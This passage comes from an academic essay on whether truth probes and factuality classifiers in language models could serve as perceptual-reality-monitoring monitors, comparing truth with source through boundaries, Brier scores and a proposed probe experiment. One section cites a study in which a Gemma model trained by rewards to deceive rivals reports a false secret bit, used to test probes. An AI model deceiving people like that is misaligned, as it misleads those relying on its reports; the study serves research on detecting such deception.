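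These experiments put models in a situation that never arises in training, and Lindsey calls the abilities highly unreliable. He did not directly demonstrate that a model represents its own states, as higher-order theories require, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness.

### Three boundaries

The probes of Brink and Tighidet treat the current input as the outside source. Ranjan's word pairs and Lindsey's inserted replies test whether the model or someone else wrote a word. Each approach draws a boundary between the model and its surroundings, and at least three are possible.

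The *input boundary* counts only the model's input text as the world and treats everything the model recalls as internal. The *training boundary* also counts what the model learned in training as the world, so only what it makes up is internal. This fits the definition of a hallucination as an output grounded in neither the training data nor the prompt. The *authorship boundary* applies to conversations and separates text written by people or other programs from text written by the model.

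Suppose a user asks a model two questions without supplying any documents. The model correctly recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It also answers that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a false claim it learned from the many texts that repeat it.

| | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" |
|---|---|---|
| **Input boundary** | Internal | Internal |
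| **Training boundary** | From the world | From the world |
| **Authorship boundary** | The model's own | The model's own |
| **Truth label** | True | False |

Each boundary puts the two answers in the same class, although a truth detector should separate them. Moving the boundary therefore changes which answers a source monitor accepts without making it a truth detector.

The training boundary comes closest to doing so, if "the world" means what the training texts describe and not just the texts. Lewis's test of dependence shows the difference. If Australia had chosen another capital, the texts would have named that city, and the model would have learned that name. The claim about the Great Wall lacks this dependence. People were repeating it before anyone had been to the Moon, so it could have entered the texts whether or not it was true. On this stricter version of the boundary, only the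 claim about Canberra has a source in the world.

Even then, a model can give a true answer without a suitable source, because it may have learned a belief that people passed on without evidence but that turned out to be right. It can also give a false answer with a good source if a fact that was well documented at the time of training has since changed.

The input and authorship boundaries classify the model's earlier words differently. Suppose the model says that a museum opened in 1934, and the user asks about the museum again five turns later. The sentence containing "1934" is now part of the model's input, so it counts as outside information under the input boundary but still as the model's own under the authorship boundary. Only the authorship boundary covers the danger that Ranjan and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own mistake as something the user told it.

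### What "right now" implies

PRM's sample tags concern whether a signal reflects the world "right now", which favours the input boundary. On Michel's account, the monitor should reject a memory of something that was on a screen ten seconds ago, even though that thing caused the memory. A fact that a model learned months or years ago should therefore also count as internal.

His example of expectation is even harder to fit with the training boundary. People learn most of what they expect from past experience of the world. If learning something from the world were enough to make it external, the expectation of seeing a dog would count as external whenever someone had learned it from real dogs. But expectation is one of the signals the monitor is supposed to keep from passing as perception.

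If the tag is about accuracy, a favourable one would be correct, because Canberra is the capital right now. If the tag is about source, it should be favourable only when the cause is acting now, and no present event in Australia is producing the model's answer. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the model would go on answering "Canberra" until someone retrained it or gave it a newer text.

So if we draw the boundary where it best fits PRM, a correctly recalled fact counts as internally generated. This need not be a criticism of the answer. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital is remembering the fact, not seeing it, and PRM gives them no reason to doubt it. The monitor would be wrong only if it presented the fact as something they were perceiving. People have other grounds for trusting what they remember, and a model's answers from memory could likewise be reliable without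 counting as perception.

A detector built on the input boundary would therefore flag almost every correct answer to a trivia question. It would be useless for catching false answers to such questions, but it could help the airline check whether its chatbot is using the policy documents.

The authorship boundary fits the older sense of reality monitoring, which concerns where a memory came from, but it fits PRM less well. When people speak, they hear their own voices. The sound is real even though they produced it, so a perceptual monitor should accept it. Who said the words is a separate question, which people may have to answer later from memory.

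### Whether text counts as perception

All this assumes that a model's input plays the same role as sensory input in PRM. Lindsey calls text a model's "perceptual input", and Ranjan and colleagues describe the supplied word as a simulation of something perceived. The comparison has some basis, since the text comes from outside the model and the model's processing depends on it in detail.

But text reaches a model much more cleanly than light reaches a brain. The software that runs a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, and no extra words appear in the input by chance, so a monitor has no noise to reject at this first step.

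Something like PRM's problem arises in the model's later layers, which add predictions and associations to what the model has read. A reply can then contain a word that was never in the input, as when Gemma fails to repeat a supplied word, which happens frequently. The model also takes in its own sentences through the same route as the user's. This is closer to the situation in the brain, where imagined and perceived signals share the same visual areas. A monitor might therefore be useful in a language model, even though it would not be separating signals from noise in the senses.

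If reading is perception for a language model, the model most plausibly perceives the text. Similarly, someone who reads a letter about a fire sees ink on paper, not the fire. The corresponding tag would mark a word as really present in the input. It would be correct even for a false sentence, as long as the sentence was there, just as the traveller's monitor should accept the voice that gives the wrong bus time.

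Systems with inputs other than text are easier to compare with human perception. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes models that take in and produce only text from extended models with further capacities. Michel's imagined robot is even further from a text-only model, because its colour sensors respond to the surfaces in front of it. For such a robot, or a language model connected to a live camera, the input boundary would match the one PRM draws for people. A photograph attached to a message would not be enough, because the scene it shows may have since changed.

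## Do truth-targeted detectors track the wrong property for the theory?

A factuality classifier and PRM's monitor both grade internal states, and their grades would often agree. The argument that the classifier is still the wrong kind of monitor has four premises:

1. PRM requires a monitor whose job is to sort representations by their source.
2. Engineers make factuality classifiers to sort outputs by truth.
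3. Truth and source come apart.
4. A monitor's job, not its usual agreement with some other property, fixes what it tracks.

Therefore, factuality classifiers are not PRM monitors. A monitor's "job" here is its target, the property that selection or training shaped it to detect. This conclusion applies only to the classifier, since a language model might still contain its own monitor, and a classifier might even be detecting that monitor's activity.

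### Training a monitor on correctness

The claim that PRM requires a source monitor rests mainly on Michel's account of what the discriminator is for. On the reliability reading, the monitor estimates how often signals of a certain kind are correct, and a detector trained on correctness could do this. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025), which Lau co-wrote, points toward this reading. It sketches a machine in which a second network reads the activations of a perception network and outputs the probability that the perception network's representation is veridical. The rest of the system uses this probability as an "epistemic tag". If the system sometimes finds out whether the representation was correct, engineers can train the second network to predict correctness, which is also how they build a truth probe.

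The paper's treatment of the Müller-Lyer illusion fits the accuracy reading. The lines still look unequal even though the tag signals the mistake to the system. A source tag would not signal a mistake, because the lines on the page do produce the experience.

But not all of the training methods Demin and colleagues suggest aim at accuracy. The table applies three of them to two discordant cases. In one, a straight stick looks bent because it is half under water. In the other, the signal from the eye has failed for some time, and a burst of noise happens to match an object that is really there.

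| Source of the training labels | Bent-looking stick | Matching noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Averaging representations over time** | Accept, because it looks bent every time | Reject, because the burst differs from the average |
| **Checking against another sense** | Reject, because it feels straight | Accept, because touch confirms the object |
| **Predicting each representation from earlier ones** | Accept, because the appearance is steady | Reject, because noise is hard to predict |

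Only checking against another sense gives the same verdicts as the accuracy reading. The verdicts from averaging and prediction match the source reading, although the paper presents both as ways to estimate whether a representation is veridical. The labels used in adversarial training, a further method, also record source.

The paper only sketches these methods, and it is about "functional sentience", a notion its authors define for use in engineering, so it is weak evidence about what PRM requires. But it shows that one of the theory's authors is willing to train a monitor on correctness. A defender of PRM who agrees with training it that way should reject the first premise, and would need another reason to deny that a factuality classifier is a PRM monitor. Michel's account of the discriminator's function supports the first premise better.

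### Truth labels and the recall signal

Someone could accept that PRM needs a source monitor but argue that factuality classifiers already are source monitors, regardless of how they are labeled. The detectors that Cheang and colleagues tested responded mainly to whether a model was recalling something it had learned, and recalling differs from guessing in its source.

This describes the cue that the detectors use, which may not be their target. When a truth probe accepts a falsehood that the model learned in training, its makers count that as an error and try to improve the probe, which they wouldn't do if they had built it to detect recall. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that truth labels follow human knowledge of the world. People can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false by checking a map, without knowing how the model would label it, so the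 label carries no information about what happened inside the model.

The same paper argues that probes should allow for statements that are neither true nor false. This third verdict would bring a classifier slightly closer to PRM's monitor, because in PRM an unfavourable tag leads the belief system to form no belief rather than the opposite belief. But the verdict would still describe the statement rather than what produced it.

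A recall detector also tracks the wrong source for PRM. The input boundary fits the theory best. Under it, the monitor should mark both a recalled fact and a guess as internal, but a recall detector accepts the recalled fact.

The recall signal exists before anyone trains a probe to read it. If some part of a language model used that signal to determine when to rely on the model's answers, that part's target could be the source of an answer, even if the target of the engineer's probe was truth. In the Bielik models, however, a clear familiarity signal had almost no effect on whether the model refused to answer.

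### How often truth and source disagree

Few people would deny that a representation's truth can fail to indicate its source, but it is less clear that this happens often enough to matter. If it happens in a fraction δ of cases, a perfect truth detector misidentifies the source in exactly that fraction. If δ were one in 10,000, a brain that used a truth detector would behave almost exactly like one that used a source monitor.

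Human perception may be close to this, since accurate hallucinations are presumably very rare, but language models are not, at least on the boundary that fits PRM. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 trivia questions from memory and gets 800 right. A perfect truth detector would accept those 800 answers, while a perfect monitor for the current input would accept none, because none came from the input, so the two would disagree on 80% of cases.

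Benchmarks can make disagreement look rarer than it is. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines two labels for answers compared with reference answers. Under the faithfulness label, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the references don't support. Under the factual-correctness label, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the references or that annotators judge untrue. A correct detail that the references omit is therefore a hallucination under the first label but not the second.

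However, the second label depends on the reference as well as on truth. If the reference wrongly gives 1911 as a museum's opening year, the correct answer, 1921, contradicts it and counts as a hallucination on both labels. The mistake in the reference makes a case of disagreement look like agreement.

### What fixes a monitor's job

When no training case is discordant, an engineer who labels by truth and one who labels by source train identical probes. If the engineers' aims determine each probe's job, the two probes track different properties despite having the same weights. Critics of the fourth premise may find this hard to accept.

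Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two sets of labels "perfect aliasing" and tests its effects in a simple game. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give its opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either.

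In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, such a probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. It ranked them almost perfectly backwards, as a detector of the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it also had about twice as many examples. Results varied in a Llama model, where two probes that were both perfect on new ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals.

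Training on labels that coincide therefore doesn't determine how a probe will respond to cases where they differ. A defender of the fourth premise can accept this, because the premise is about a monitor's function, not its responses. The problem is also less pressing for factuality classifiers than for brains. An answer key marks a lucky guess correct and a learned falsehood wrong, so ordinary truth labels include cases where correctness and provenance differ, which makes it fairly clear which property the engineer wants to detect.

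We could instead decide what a monitor tracks by what its tags covary with, but that would not make the classifier a source monitor. A favourable tag can accompany truth more often than source, so PRM's own monitor might track truth too. Accounts based on a tag's effect on belief may have the same result. Someone who holds one of these views should probably reject both the first and fourth premises. The argument needs an account such as Neander's, which is a reasonable view of monitors but not one philosophers have settled on.

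### Confidence as a test for HOT-2

A 2024 proposal would test language models for HOT-2, the indicator based on PRM's monitor, by measuring how well they judge their own performance. The model answers questions that depend on something like perception, such as reading comprehension, and gives the probability that each answer is right. Researchers then disturb its activations so that it does worse on some questions, and repeat the test. If the model's confidence falls on the questions it now gets wrong, it has apparently detected the change in its own processing.

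The proposal measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

*B*(*p*, *c*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's confidence in answer *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The model passes if its new confidence predicts its new results better than its old confidence does. Suppose a model was 90% confident on each of two questions and now gets the first right and the second wrong. Its old reports score (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41 on the new results. If it now reports 90% and 30%, its new reports score (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, so it passes.

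The idea has some support in PRM. Michel suggests that the brain may reuse some of the discriminator's computations for explicit confidence ratings, and he notes that people with blindsight cannot bet accurately on their performance in the blind part of the visual field. He calls this hypothesis speculative. Even if it is right, well-calibrated confidence is not enough to show that a system has a discriminator, because the system could be well calibrated for other reasons.

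One such reason is that the question alone can indicate whether the model will be correct. Anyone can predict that a model is more likely to be right about the capital of France than about a minor Spanish king. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore divides what a model's activations contain into a public part, which any model could extract from the question, and a private part, such as whether the model managed to retrieve a memory. It frames the problem as predicting one model's correctness from the activations of another model that reads the same question, where any success must come from the public part. The disturbance in the 2024 proposal serves a similar purpose, but a model that can see its own answer might notice that the answer looks wrong. Asking for its confidence before it answers would remove this possibility.

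Even a fully introspective version of the test would have the same problem as factuality classifiers, because the score depends on correctness. Suppose a model reads some words from a garbled passage and is right about them 70% of the time. It fills in other words from background knowledge and is right about those 95% of the time. The model would get the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.7 for the words it read and 0.95 for those it filled in. With equal numbers of each, that score is about 0.13. A model that instead gave 0.95 to the words it read and 0.7 to the others would be marking source, as PRM's monitor is supposed to do, but its expected score would be worse, at about 0.19.

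Researchers could keep the disturbance but ask the model for the probability that each word was in the passage rather than added by the model, then score its reports against records of the input. The reports may still be unreliable. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, cite research showing that what language models say about their uncertainty does not reliably match their actual uncertainty.

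### Experiences with a mistaken tag

PRM allows its monitor to be wrong about source, as when it accepts noise as signal and the person hallucinates. Higher-order theorists have debated for decades what happens when a higher-order state misdescribes the state below it. That debate helps show whether PRM could also allow a monitor with a different target.

In the standard example, a person's first-order state represents red, but their higher-order state represents them as seeing blue. Whether the person experiences red or blue, the state that represents the other color seems to contribute nothing to the experience. Ned Block raises an extreme version in which there is no first-order state for the person's awareness to make conscious.

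In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown (2019) reply with real cases that come close to this. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces and objects, which they describe lucidly and recognise as a visual deficit. In ordinary peripheral vision, people seem to see more colour and detail than the eye supplies.

Their third case comes from experiments by Rahnev and colleagues, who showed people patterns at attended and unattended locations. They made the unattended patterns stronger, so people could tell pattern from noise equally well in both places. But people reported seeing a pattern more often at the unattended location, whether or not one was there. This happens because attention makes the first-order signal less variable, while the brain applies the same criterion everywhere. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 1 at the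 attended location and 2 at the unattended one, and a pattern raises the average signal by the same amounts. Sensitivity (*d*′) is then 1 in both places. With a criterion of 1.5, people would report a pattern with these frequencies.

| | Attended | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| **No pattern** | 7% | 23% |
| **Pattern present** | 31% | 60% |

Lau and Brown argue that setting the criterion is a higher-order process, because it depends on the statistics of the brain's own signals. If noise crosses the criterion when there is no pattern, the person apparently has an experience whose higher-order description is wrong about its source.

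Lau and Brown then consider two ways to fit such cases into higher-order theory. On the first, consciousness consists in having the higher-order state, so a complete experience is possible without a first-order state. On the second, joint determination, the higher-order state might represent "I am vividly perceiving the content of first-order representation F", and F supplies the detail. If F is missing, the person has a sense of seeing a colour, but no particular colour. PRM resembles joint determination, since its pointer refers to a first-order signal without copying it. Lau and Brown do not argue strongly for joint determination. They think we will need experiments to decide, and they worry that it explains less than the traditional theory, because it is unclear how merely referring to a state could make it conscious.

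On either view, the higher-order state describes the person as perceiving something, and it can be wrong. A truth detector's tag describes a content as correct, and even an accurate tag does not describe the person as perceiving anything. For example, someone who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia could have a higher-order state marking that content as true without seeming to see anything.

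PRM therefore seems to allow a monitor's tag to be false, but not to mean something other than what the theory requires. Whether a monitor trained to detect truth could qualify depends on how tags get their meaning. If they get it from training, the monitor has the wrong tag. If they get it from how the rest of the system uses them, the monitor could qualify, provided the system treated its favourable tag as a sign of present perception.

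### What a source monitor would still lack

Tracking the right property would not be enough to make even a perfect source detector a PRM monitor. Suppose engineers improved Brink and colleagues' probe until it always correctly identified whether an answer came from the supplied passage or from the model's memory. Under PRM, three more conditions would matter.

A reality monitor must monitor perceptual states. The probe reads activations at the end of an answer, after the model has chosen what to write, so it monitors something closer to speech than to perception. It would be a better candidate for a reality monitor if it read the activations that represent the passage and marked which words were really there. Demin and colleagues add that the signals must be "qualitative", with graded similarities that the system can use, such as red being closer to pink than to blue. Michel treats this as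 a separate question about what experiences are like, not what makes them conscious.

The monitor must also belong to the system. A probe does not, because engineers can remove it without changing anything the model does. Chandaria and colleagues find no separate metacognitive system in current language models that watches and evaluates the first-order processing, though they do report signs of internal monitoring. Macar and colleagues found that models rely on an internal two-stage circuit to detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations. This ability appears only late in training, and it improves by about 50% when researchers disable the activation patterns behind the model's refusals.

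Detecting an injected concept is closer to judging source than judging truth, since a concept such as "bread" is neither true nor false on its own. The mechanism that detects it may be closer to PRM's monitor than any factuality classifier is. But researchers have measured whether the model reports the concept when asked, which is quite different from automatically tagging everything the model takes in.

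Finally, the tag must drive belief. An engineer can use a probe's score to block an answer, but this changes what the user sees and not what the model believes. Sending the score back into the model might not be enough either. Demin and colleagues illustrate the use of a tag with the rule

*D* = argmaxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*S*)*E*(*S*),

which selects the interpretation *i* of a signal *S* with the highest product of its own score, *f*ᵢ(*S*), and the tag, *E*(*S*). As written, the tag cannot affect the choice. If "red" scores 0.7 and "brown" 0.3, a tag of 0.9 gives 0.63 and 0.27, while a tag of 0.1 gives 0.07 and 0.03, so "red" wins both times. The tag matters only if the products compete with something outside the signal, such as an existing belief with a weight of 0.5. "Red" then wins with the high tag and loses with the low one. The authors say that the exact function could be different.

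PRM also requires the resulting disposition to be stubborn. In Demin and colleagues' example, an agent detects a pain signal, checks for damage and finds none, after which the signal stops having any effect. They say this would not be pain as people know it. A language model that received a probe's score as a line of text could probably ignore it if a user said the probe was broken.

### A test on discordant cases

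Researchers can test whether truth-trained detectors respond to truth or to source. They would collect four kinds of answer from one model: recalled truths, learned falsehoods, lucky guesses and wrong guesses. An answer key would supply the truth labels, and Cheang and colleagues' method of blocking attention to the subject of a question could help separate recall from guessing. The researchers would then train two probes of the same design on the same activations, one with truth labels and one with source labels. They would score both only on new lucky guesses and learned falsehoods, where truth and source labels disagree.

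On those cases the truth and source labels are exact opposites. Every pair that a probe ranks correctly by truth is a pair that it ranks wrongly by source, so

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(source) = 1.

Jayabahu derives the same identity for the ally and rival game, so each probe needs only one number. For example, a score of 0.2 on truth is a score of 0.8 on source.

The mix of training examples affects how to interpret the results. In an ordinary mix, perhaps 90% of recalled answers are true and 10% of guesses are. A truth-trained probe that can detect only recall will give learned falsehoods a score of 0.9 and lucky guesses 0.1. This ranks every discordant pair wrongly, even though these scores are the best estimates of truth based on recall alone. In a balanced mix, half of the recalled answers and half of the guesses are true, so recall no longer helps to predict truth. The truth-trained probe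 should get the following AUROCs on truth.

| What the probe can read | Ordinary mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether a recalled answer is true** | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| **Only whether the model recalled or guessed** | Near 0 | About 0.5 |
| **Only the wording of the answer** | Same as a text-only control | Same as a text-only control |

To score near 1, a probe only has to rank lucky guesses above learned falsehoods. It doesn't have to tell lucky guesses from wrong ones, which may be impossible from activations. The source-trained probe should score near 0 on truth with either mix, as long as recall is easy to detect. Cheang and colleagues' probes separated true from false recalled answers only weakly, which suggests a score modestly above 0.5 in the balanced mix.

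If the score is near 0, someone who thinks that covariation determines what a monitor tracks would call the probe a recall detector, while a defender of the four premises would call it a poor truth detector. The test can therefore show what such probes respond to, but not whether a monitor's job determines what it tracks.

The test would also need a text-only classifier as a control, because the visible text alone did so well in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* It would need a control for training material too, since a poor score might come from poor training examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on exam questions generally did worse on such questions than probes trained on simple factual statements. With 200 discordant cases of each kind, chance alone would produce AUROCs between roughly 0.44 and 0.56. Collecting 200 lucky guesses would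 take about 73,000 guesses at birthdays, but only about 400 at yes-or-no questions.

The closest published experiment compares correctness with the model's opinion of its own answer, rather than with the answer's source. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) sorts answers by whether they are correct and whether the model endorses them when asked separately. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives a 0.86 probability that this is right. The probe comes from the difference between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones, where the two properties agree. The paper then tests whether the probe ranks correct but rejected answers above wrong but endorsed ones. It concludes that self-judgement is a substantial source of ambiguity about what correctness probes measure.

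Nobody appears to have published the version that compares truth with source, though research on probes moves quickly and someone may have run it. Brink and colleagues have in effect done half of a related version, in which the source is the supplied passage, and truth and source disagree when the model recalls a truth or copies a falsehood. They ran their source-trained probe on prompts that contradicted the model's memory, where most answers are recalled truths or copied falsehoods. The other half would train the same probe on truth labels and run it on the same prompts. This related version cannot separate truth from recall, because the true answers are also the recalled ones, but it uses the boundary that fits PRM best.
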